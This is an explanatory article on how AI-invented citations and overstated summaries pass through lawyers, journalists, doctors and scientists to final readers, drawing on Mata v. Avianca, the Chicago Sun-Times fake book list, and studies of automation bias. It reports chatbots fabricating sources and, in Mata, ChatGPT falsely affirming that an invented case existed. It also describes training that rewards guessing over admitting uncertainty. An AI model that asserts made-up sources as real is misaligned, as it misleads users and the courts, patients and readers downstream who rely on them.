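# How AI errors reach readers through people who pass them on

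## How does a reader lose sight of an AI source?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that people use through a conversation window. Lawyers, consultants, officials, doctors, journalists and scientists now use them to look for sources and draft documents. Some of the output is false, and a share of it ends up in court filings, reports, slides, medical records and papers, read by people who didn't use a chatbot and don't know that anyone else did.

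People usually call such an error a *hallucination*, a plausible statement by an AI model that is false or has no basis in any source. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and pastes the answer into a brief, a colleague signs the brief, and a judge reads it. Roughly this happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous. The two lawyers are *intermediaries*, people or organisations that take model output and pass it on under their own name. Each transfer of the text from one person or document to the next is a *hand-over*. The judge is the *final reader*, someone who relies on the document and had no part in producing it. The text's *provenance* is the record of where it came from and what people did to it along the way. Usually no such record exists by the time the brief reaches the judge.

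None of this requires bad faith, and deliberate disinformation is a separate subject. Most of the people in these chains believed what they passed on or did not stop to question it.

### Why models invent references

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods and placed the degree at Harvard. Llama gave a third title and placed the degree at MIT in 2007. None had the right title or year, but any of the three would look normal in a footnote.

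Their explanation follows the two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to the distribution of language in a large collection of text. To generate only valid statements, a model would have to be able, in effect, to tell valid statements from plausible errors. So Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a yes-or-no classifier, test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove a bound:

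$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share that the classifier gets wrong. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ is a calibration term that tends to be small after pretraining. Spelling has a learnable pattern, so the classifier does well and the bound on generated errors is low. Birthdays have no pattern, so the classifier can do little better than guess at random on those missing from the training data. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the bound for those birthdays approaches 100 per cent. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

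A reference has a very regular form (surname, title, journal, volume, page), but its details are as arbitrary as a birthday. We would therefore expect a model to get the form right even when it doesn't know the details. The common explanation that the model is "just autocomplete", a program that continues patterns one word at a time, is only partly right, because the bound holds for any model fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it works word by word.

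Developers try to remove such errors in the second stage, post-training, but some survive. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which also rewards guessing.

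How far this can be fixed is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the exam explanation beside a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and beside evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their uncertainty. These are compatible, because a model can have such a signal and still have learned to answer anyway. Being right on every input is also much harder than being reliable on the questions people actually ask. For *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Thai law, researchers checked every section that 33 models cited from memory against the statute book. The 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations, while several small open models invented around a fifth of theirs. The risk of an invented citation therefore depends heavily on which model the intermediary used, and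 that is one of the first facts to be lost when an answer is passed on.

### Five kinds of citation error

A citation can be wrong in several ways, some much easier to notice than others. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors that turn up in American court filings into five kinds. In the table, the wrong-page example is one the researchers made up for testing, and the other four come from real cases.

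| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | Looking it up |
| Mismatched name | An attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | Looking it up |
| Wrong page | The citation points to page 511; the passage is on page 514. | The text, with its page numbers |
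| Misquotation | A plaintiff quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO* that does not appear in the decision. | The text |
| Misrepresented content | An attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words. The opinion contains nothing on that point. | Reading the text and understanding it |

The first kind is a *fabricated reference*, a citation to a case, paper or book that does not exist. The last is a *misrepresented source*, a real source cited for something it does not say. The right-hand column uses a division from *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by the same researchers. A database look-up settles the first two kinds, while the other three require reading the opinion itself. Fabricated references get the headlines because they are absurd and easy to prove. A misrepresented source is worse for the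 final reader, since a quick search will turn up a real case and seem to confirm the citation.

Real errors don't always fit a single type on a list. One citation can have both a wrong name and a false quotation. For scientific references, *HALLMARK* (2026) uses a finer scheme of 14 types, ranging from placeholder author names, which can be spotted without a look-up, to titles that differ from a real paper's by a word or two. *HALLMARK* tested the scheme on 72 invented citations that had occurred in practice, and 79 per cent fitted a single type cleanly.

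### What each hand-over removes and adds

Copying comes first. In the chat window the answer sits below the user's question, next to a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, on a page that could belong to nothing except a chatbot. The user selects two paragraphs and pastes them into a document. The notice stays behind, and so does the question. (Now and then a scrap of chatbot phrasing comes along by accident.)

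A reader who doesn't see the question put to the AI loses a clue about how far to trust the answer. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put the same topics to ten models with and without a request for references. Without the request, 3,030 responses contained no formal citations. With it, between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent of the citations, depending on the model, matched nothing in three scholarly databases. Every model did worse when asked for "recent" references than when asked for "seminal" ones. These were mostly small or older models, and a spot check found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real, so the true rates of invention are somewhat lower. Still, someone who saw the request "find me recent papers supporting this" would know to be careful with the resulting list, but the final reader sees only the list.

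The next step is rewriting, which removes hedges. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), the best measurement of this loss, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. It looked for three ways a summary can overstate a finding: turning a statement about a counted group into one about a whole category, turning a past-tense result about a sample ("patients benefited") into a general claim in the present tense ("patients benefit"), and turning a description into advice ("patients should receive").

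Taking all models together, summaries of abstracts were about twice as likely as the originals to contain a broad conclusion. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with between 65 and 80 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, depending on the prompt. The figure of 80 came from the prompt that explicitly told the model to avoid inaccuracies, an instruction that made broad conclusions more common across the models. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Human experts had also summarised the full articles for a medical digest. Their summaries stayed close to the articles, and the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as theirs to contain broad generalisations.

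Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the original made the broader claim, not whether that claim was justified, and a change of tense is minor on its own. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently. But their result covers a kind of error that a search for fake references can't catch, because the cited study exists and the link works, and only a qualifier such as "in this sample" is missing.

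People lose more information when they work from such summaries. Peter Vandermeersch, a senior European journalist, summarised reports with AI tools and wrote his newsletter from the summaries. In the newsletter, loose paraphrases appeared as direct quotations from real people, which made the text more definite than the summaries it came from. According to Columbia Journalism Review, 15 of his 53 posts contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated.

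Editing does not reliably remove AI errors. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes how his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still went to print with 26 faulty quotations. Unless somebody checks the sources, each round of editing makes an invented quotation read a little better.

Slides compress further, with room for only a conclusion and perhaps half a reference. The speaker notes and full bibliography are elsewhere in the file, and a colleague who copies the slide into a new deck leaves them behind. Documented cases are scarce, most likely because organisations seldom publish their slide decks and whoever finds a mistake in one can fix it quietly. The clearest example comes from a body that does publish its decks, the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on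 vaccines.

In June 2025 Lyn Redwood, a former leader of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, was due to speak to the committee about thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. One of her slides, posted two days ahead, cited a 2008 rat study in the journal *Neurotoxicology* as evidence of long-term effects on the brain. The supposed lead author, Robert Berman, said he knew of no such paper, Tirrell reports in *Presentation for CDC advisers appears to cite nonexistent study*. He had published a study with a similar title that year, but it was in another journal, used mice, and did not find the harm the slide described. The slide came down the same day. *As CDC vaccine experts debate study data, U fact-checker finds errors* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) reports that David Boulware, an infectious-disease professor in Minnesota, caught the error when he looked for the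 study because the claim struck him as very strong.

Boulware suspected that AI had helped to assemble the slides, but this was never confirmed. The reference fits the pattern of an AI error, with a real author and a nearly correct title, but people also garble references unaided, and no slide case with confirmed AI use seems to be on the public record. The episode does show how thin the protection was, since it depended on the chance that an outsider was curious and the slides were online before the meeting.

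The hand-overs so far remove things, but a signature or letterhead adds the sender's credibility. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss measured this effect in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave students identical articles, attributed to a trusted source for some and to a distrusted one for others, and more readers moved towards the article's view when the source was trusted. A chatbot's answer gains credibility in the same way when it appears under the name of a law firm or a consultancy such as Deloitte Australia. It's sensible for readers to trust the name, because a careful firm's name is ordinarily good evidence that somebody checked.

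Hovland and Weiss also went back to their students about four weeks later, and by then the gap had closed. The students still had opinions about the subject, but the source no longer affected them. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. In their 2004 meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found it mainly under particular conditions, such as when people learn about the doubtful source only after taking in the message. Chatbot users know the source from the start, so the effect may well be weaker for them.

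More generally, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued in *Source Monitoring* (1993) that people mostly infer where a memory came from, using clues such as how vivid it is and what surrounded it, because the memory itself does not usually include a record of its source. A chatbot's answer and an encyclopedia paragraph read on the same screen on the same afternoon leave few clues to tell them apart. An intermediary could therefore lose the provenance without copying any text, by remembering the claim and forgetting the chat. None of these experiments involved chatbots, so this is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

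Finally, the next document cites the report. This is normal practice, since writers cite what they read. In science, according to Naser, later authors who rely on a paper with an invented reference inherit that reference, and the chain of false attribution is hard to unwind. A careful reader who follows the new document's footnote will find a real publication by a real organisation, but no link to the AI model two steps back.

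### Can readers tell from the text alone?

Readers can lose sight of an AI source partly because they often cannot recognise machine-written prose. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tested untrained readers on stories, news articles and recipes. The readers did no better than chance at telling text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, from human writing, and short training sessions raised their accuracy to 55 per cent at most. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman ran six experiments with 4,600 participants, who failed to pick out generated personal profiles. Participants took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but the models used both.

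Practice seems to help readers recognise AI text. For a 2025 study, *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer recruited people who use chatbots heavily for their own writing. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong on one article out of 300. But those readers had whole articles and were looking for machine text. A judge or a patient is reading for some other purpose, and the AI's contribution may be two citations in an otherwise human document, which have no prose style to recognise. Even readers who recognise AI text can't tell from that alone whether it is true.

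### Fifteen books for the summer

In one case, every step by which an AI error reached readers is public. On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a supplement called "Heat Index" that included a summer reading list of 15 books. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had printed the section three days earlier. The list recommended "The Last Algorithm" by Andy Weir and "Nightshade Market" by Min Jin Lee. Both are real novelists, but neither had written the book listed under their name, as Lee pointed out publicly. According to CBS News, the last five titles on the list were real, including "Atonement" and "Dandelion Wine". The first ten did not exist as described.

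The chain began with Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago who used AI for the list and did not check the output. He told the technology site 404 Media that he normally did check and had no excuse this time. *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)* (Miller, 2025) reproduces this exchange and the newspaper's statement. The list had no byline, though Buscaglia's name was on most of the other articles.

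Buscaglia's client was King Features, a syndicate owned by the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and ready-made supplements to newspapers. King Features had a strict policy against AI-made material and said that he had not disclosed his use of AI. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at the syndicate was supposed to edit the copy. So Buscaglia handed over the text without the one fact that would have triggered an alarm, and King Features then passed it to newspapers with its own name behind it.

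Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, read the summer guide before it went to print. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, its spokesman Victor Lim said that because the material came from a newspaper publisher, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". The newsroom in Philadelphia had no part in the supplement either. Each organisation took the previous one's name as evidence that the material had been checked, and quite possibly no one in the chain had checked it.

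The *Sun-Times* also did not tell readers that the section came from outside its newsroom, which it called unacceptable in its statement. A subscriber in Chicago was three hand-overs away from the model and therefore could see none of them, only the newspaper's name.

Readers caught the fake book list, not editors. A book podcaster noticed it and posted about it on Threads, a second person put it on Bluesky, and by Tuesday it was national news. It helped that thousands of people know which books Isabel Allende has written. Less famous names got through more easily. Another article in the section quoted a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado of whom 404 Media could find no trace. The paper's later review, *Special section with fake book list plagued with additional errors*, found more errors. One commenter on Miller's post recalled reading the insert on the Sunday evening,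 thinking that the prose sounded machine-made, and wondering whether he could tell the difference. He did nothing about it, though there was little he could have done.

In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of mishaps like this one at news organisations. This case is unusual mainly because every party explained itself in public. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, wrote in an apology that "AI didn't submit the stories, or send them out to partners" (quoted by Belshaw in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*). She wrote that people had done that and had made choices at every step.

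The invented titles kept circulating after the correction. Later that year Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media about patrons asking for the books. The patrons had plausible titles and the names of real authors, and did not realise that an AI model had made the books up.

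## Why do people pass on AI output without checking it?

The freelance writer behind the summer reading list could have caught the invented books in a few minutes with a search engine. Most fabricated references are as easy to catch, and the people who pass them on usually know how to check them and risk their own reputations by not doing so. Psychologists studied this kind of lapse long before chatbots existed. They call it *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

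### Doctors with bad advice

Early research on automation bias came from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts how Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought this research together in 2010 and explained the bias by how people divide their attention. People have limited attention, and they shift it away from whatever a machine seems to be handling. Unlike a cockpit warning light, a chatbot also gives a fluent explanation, which makes its advice more believable.

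In a trial in Pakistan, doctors made less accurate diagnoses when AI advice contained errors, even though they had been taught to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports how 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes between June and August 2025. The teaching was part of a 20-hour course that all of them had completed. Half, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations. The other half saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the advice. Assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in gave the first group an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The share of first-choice diagnoses that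 were correct was 90.5 per cent in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

Only half the cases contained errors, so the damage in those cases was presumably about twice the average. But because the trial had no group without AI, some of the gap may come from help the second group didn't get rather than harm from bad advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having 46 dermatology physicians answer each of 16 questions twice, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Before giving their final answer, the physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the AI's help. The physicians corrected 110 of their initial errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

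In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one. When the physician thought none of the sources supported the AI, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and a physician who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, the difference is very large, and source support is exactly what a careful person looks for.

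Not every study finds much automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. One likely reason is that a pathologist has to look at the tissue image anyway, whereas a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents sees only its answer.

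### What workers admit to

Experiments with planted errors can't show how common unchecked use is in ordinary work. The main evidence comes from three company-backed surveys, all of which rely on people's own accounts.

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, of whom 32,352 were workers. It asked those who used AI at work how often they had relied on AI output without evaluating the information. Of those who answered, 66 per cent said they had, 24 per cent "rarely" and 42 per cent "sometimes" or more often. In the same way, 55 per cent had presented AI-generated content as their own, 16 per cent rarely and 39 per cent at least sometimes. The widely quoted 66 per cent, like the 55 per cent, therefore includes people who may have done so only once. But Gillespie and colleagues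 point out that people tend to under-report things they feel they shouldn't do, and 56 per cent said that AI use had led them to make mistakes in their work.

The rates behind these averages vary widely between countries. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) summary for China, 78 per cent had relied on AI output without evaluating it and 87 per cent had presented AI content as their own. In the New Zealand summary, the figures were 51 and 43 per cent, though some of the gap may reflect how willing people are to admit this. The university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises clients on AI, paid for the research. The university team says it worked independently.

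BetterUp, a coaching company, ran the second survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They coined the word *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork*, 40 per cent of 1,150 full-time American desk workers surveyed in September 2025 had received workslop in the previous month. In January 2026 Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock reported in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* that 53 per cent of respondents said at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality, and one in ten said half or more was. Workslop includes more than false statements, so these figures don't measure hallucinations. BetterUp, whose chief executive is Robichaux, sells a remedy for the problem.

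The third survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Six of the seven authors worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools for offices, and the result is unfavorable to such tools. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such research, gives self-report as the survey's main limitation. The survey also captured a single moment, so it can't show whether confidence causes the lack of scrutiny. If it does, people would check AI output least on the subjects they know least about, which are often the ones they ask a chatbot about.

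### The arithmetic of skipped checks

Even when each reference is unlikely to be false, a report with many references can be likely to contain a false one. If a report has 20 references and each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This assumes that errors occur independently. In practice they probably cluster, since one bad chat can supply several, so fewer reports would contain an error but those that do would contain more.

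The same error rate looks reassuring to someone who does check. A person who looks up five of the 20 references has a 77 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. After a few documents like that, they can easily conclude that checking is a waste of time.

Adding reviewers helps less than expected, because a reviewer who knows that colleagues will also read the report has less reason to look closely. Three reviewers who each independently catch half the errors let 12.5 per cent through. If each of them checks only one time in five, 73 per cent of the errors get through, and if each assumes that another has checked, nearly all of them do.

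Something like this seems to happen in science. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collected survey responses from 97 researchers, 94 of them valid. Of the 94, 41.5 per cent said they pasted in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 76.7 per cent did not check references thoroughly, and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake one. Asked who was mainly responsible for accurate citations, 91.5 per cent said the authors and 3.2 per cent said the reviewers. So reviewers leave the checking to authors, many of whom rely on whoever compiled the entry.

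The figure of 41.5 per cent measures a habit of not checking more than it measures the use of AI, because most respondents got their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which is usually reliable. It is more relevant here that 13 of 75 AI users said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The sample is small and partly self-selected, and 86.7 per cent claimed to verify their references, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that respondents overstated their diligence.

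The cost of a check also falls on one person while most of the benefit goes to another. Let C be the time it takes to check a document, p the chance that it contains a false reference, q the chance that somebody notices such an error and traces it back, and L what the intermediary then loses. An intermediary who thinks only of themselves will check if

$$C < p \, q \, L$$

Suppose that an intermediary needs five minutes to check each of 20 references, or 100 minutes in all, and that being caught passing on a false one would take up 40 hours. If the document has a 64% chance of containing a false reference and one faulty document in 50 is exposed, the intermediary's expected loss from not checking is 0.64 × 0.02 × 40 hours, or about 31 minutes. Skipping the check therefore saves more than an hour on average. If a faulty document wastes four hours of the reader's time, the reader's expected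 loss is about two and a half hours, none of which the intermediary bears. With these made-up figures, checking saves the intermediary time only if more than about one faulty document in 15 is exposed.

The workslop researchers similarly wrote that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", as quoted by Gizmodo. Their survey respondents spent nearly two hours on each instance, though according to AB magazine this was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. Those recipients had noticed that something was wrong, whereas a final reader who notices nothing spends no extra time and relies on the error.

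### What lawyers told the judges

Lawyers keep filing cases invented by AI, even though the opposing side has every reason to look up their citations, which makes q high, and a judge can fine them. *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (404 Media, September 2025) draws on court records from dozens of American cases in which a lawyer formally explained what went wrong.

Some lawyers had badly misjudged how likely AI output was to be wrong. One in California, whom an appeals court fined $10,000, said he hadn't known that AI tools often invent legal sources. Others cited a lack of time. A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file a brief, handed the drafting to a paralegal and didn't review the result carefully. Lawyers also cited illness, malware and an internet outage.

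Most often, the lawyers blamed their assistants. A lawyer in Florida took on an appeal for free, realised he lacked experience with appeals, and paid a freelance paralegal to help. The lawyer read the paralegal's draft and filed it without looking at the cases. In New York, a clerk drafted a document using what she called Google research. The lawyer who signed it, whose husband had recently died, didn't check the citations. A lawyer in Texas said his law clerk had used AI without his knowledge. He now requires a printout of every case his staff cite, with the relevant passage highlighted.

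Lawyers pleading for leniency have an obvious motive to mention a bereavement or a junior colleague, so we should give these explanations less weight. The admissions are more credible because they don't help the lawyer. In many of them, somebody else wrote the draft, and the lawyer who signed it read it through without opening the cases. The arithmetic of the three reviewers applies here too, though the draft is handed over within a single office.

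A few lawyers did more than that. One in Louisiana said she had verified her citations, but with an AI-assisted research tool. A lawyer in Washington, DC, put a brief through two editing programs and said he hadn't known that quotations had been added, but he also admitted ignoring a warning to double-check the citations from his research tool.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a court or an opponent attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and 40 per cent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. In 56 per cent of the cases, the filing came from the plaintiff's side. The tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

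This profile is consistent with a shortage of help. A lawyer practising alone has the same duty to check as a firm with a thousand lawyers, but has nobody to share the work with. The profile does not prove that small firms are careless, because they make up much of the American legal profession and Pfefferkorn does not compare their share of the cases with their share of all litigation. Her sample also contains only errors that somebody caught.

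### Is it just carelessness?

Many lawyers blame individual carelessness. The duty to check a filing is much older than AI, and the scandals have been in the news since 2023. "I am surprised that people are still doing this," the law librarian Carla Wale said in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A commentary in Fortune (2025) described the court cases as outliers. This view has some support, because people in similar jobs clearly differ in how careful they are. A third of those who use AI at work say they have never relied on its output without evaluating it, and five lawyers appear more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

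Carelessness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however, because some people who know or care about the problem still fall into it. Training seems to help somewhat. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that workers with AI training engage more critically and make fewer errors. But the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on this problem and still did worse with flawed advice. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, three-quarters of the respondents called invented citations a major problem or a crisis, yet two-fifths of the group pasted in entries unchecked.

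The rival view is that heavy workloads predictably lead people to skip checking. Niederhoffer and colleagues call workslop a failure of management, and 41 per cent of their respondents said that leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. The evidence that workload is a cause is weaker than that view suggests. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain used AI more complacently, but the correlation was 0.31, which means that strain accounts for about a tenth of the variation. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of hackathons (events where teams build software against the clock), found that participants who preferred to review AI output in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short. Some participants also didn't know the field well enough to judge the output.

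The case that tool design contributes is stronger. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the AI's explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it by making users more confident in the system. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues deferred to the AI most often when the screen showed a source that seemed to support the wrong answer.

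The way AI tools are designed can also cause people to pass on errors when they never meant to use AI for research. Maxim Topaz, who leads a healthcare AI team at Columbia University, used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes how one of them silently inserted a fabricated source into a manuscript. The reference got past several layers of peer review before an editor questioned it. "If it can happen to me, it can happen to anyone," Topaz told CBS News, and the experience led him to search millions of medical papers for other fabricated references. An author who checks every reference before a final AI polish has no obvious reason to check them again afterward, and would find the addition only by comparing the two versions.

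Carelessness is often a fair description of an individual error. Reading the cases cited in a brief is part of a lawyer's job, even on a short deadline. But carelessness can't explain why the errors became common when they did. Lawyers were overworked before 2022, as Pfefferkorn notes, and scientists were already copying references from one another without reading the originals. That was usually harmless, because somebody earlier in the chain had normally seen a real document. When the chain starts with a chatbot, perhaps nobody has, and the same shortcut can pass on an invented source.

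## How have invented cases reached judges?

An invented source is easier to trace from chatbot to final reader in the courts than anywhere else, because a judge can order the people who passed it on to explain themselves under oath and then publish their answers. The fullest account is still Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, issued in New York in June 2023.

### The request for more cases

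Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, an air travel treaty that sets a two-year limit for claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, hoped to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and thought it was a kind of super search engine.

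Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The answer discussed the law in general terms and cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that didn't exist. In the prompts that Castel quotes from this research, Schwartz asked only for an argument or for cases supporting it, and never whether the argument was right.

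Schwartz wrote a brief from these excerpts, without the full text of any of the decisions ChatGPT invented. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had checked it for flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

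Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases, and they named seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access. At some point he looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. The court also searched without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

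On 25 April the lawyers relied on the chatbot again. They filed an affidavit, once more written by Schwartz and signed by LoDuca, with eight of the nine "opinions" attached. ChatGPT had generated six of them. *Varghese* began as a suit over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Another of the opinions cited itself as precedent. LoDuca said he was unable to locate the ninth decision, which was also invented and which the court had requested because *Varghese* cited it. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and thought that anyone who read its opening passages would have seen this.

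Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. His first sworn account implied that this answer had reassured him. In his second, he said he had already suspected the truth and the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the changing story as evidence of bad faith. On either version, asking a model about its own output does not replace *verification*, which means checking that a source exists and says what it is cited for.

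On 25 May, Schwartz first admitted that the cases were fake. Avianca's lawyers had taken two weeks to expose the problem, and his admission came ten weeks after that. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem after Avianca's reply.

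### What Charlotin's list counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, was teaching about the limits of language models in April 2025 when he noticed how little data there was on cases like *Mata* and started a public list. Around May 2025 it had 129 cases, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court cases*. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) put the total at 719 in January 2026. The list itself, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, had 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, and by 23 November it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

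Each entry in Charlotin's list is a decision in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on invented material. The list includes people who represented themselves, although The Decoder attributed all 129 cases to lawyers in its headline. Some judges issued only a warning, not a punishment. One entry can cover many errors. For *Mata*, Charlotin records ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones.

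The count is in practice a minimum, because it leaves out invented cases that nobody notices, that a lawyer quietly withdraws, or that a judge disregards without comment. However, Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, which raises the figure slightly. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, so the American share partly reflects how well he can search there.

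Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted the entries by who was responsible. Among the American entries, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved a lawyer. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributed 64 of his 100 confirmed or suspected entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. We can't tell from these counts which group is more careful, because nobody knows how many filings either group writes with AI.

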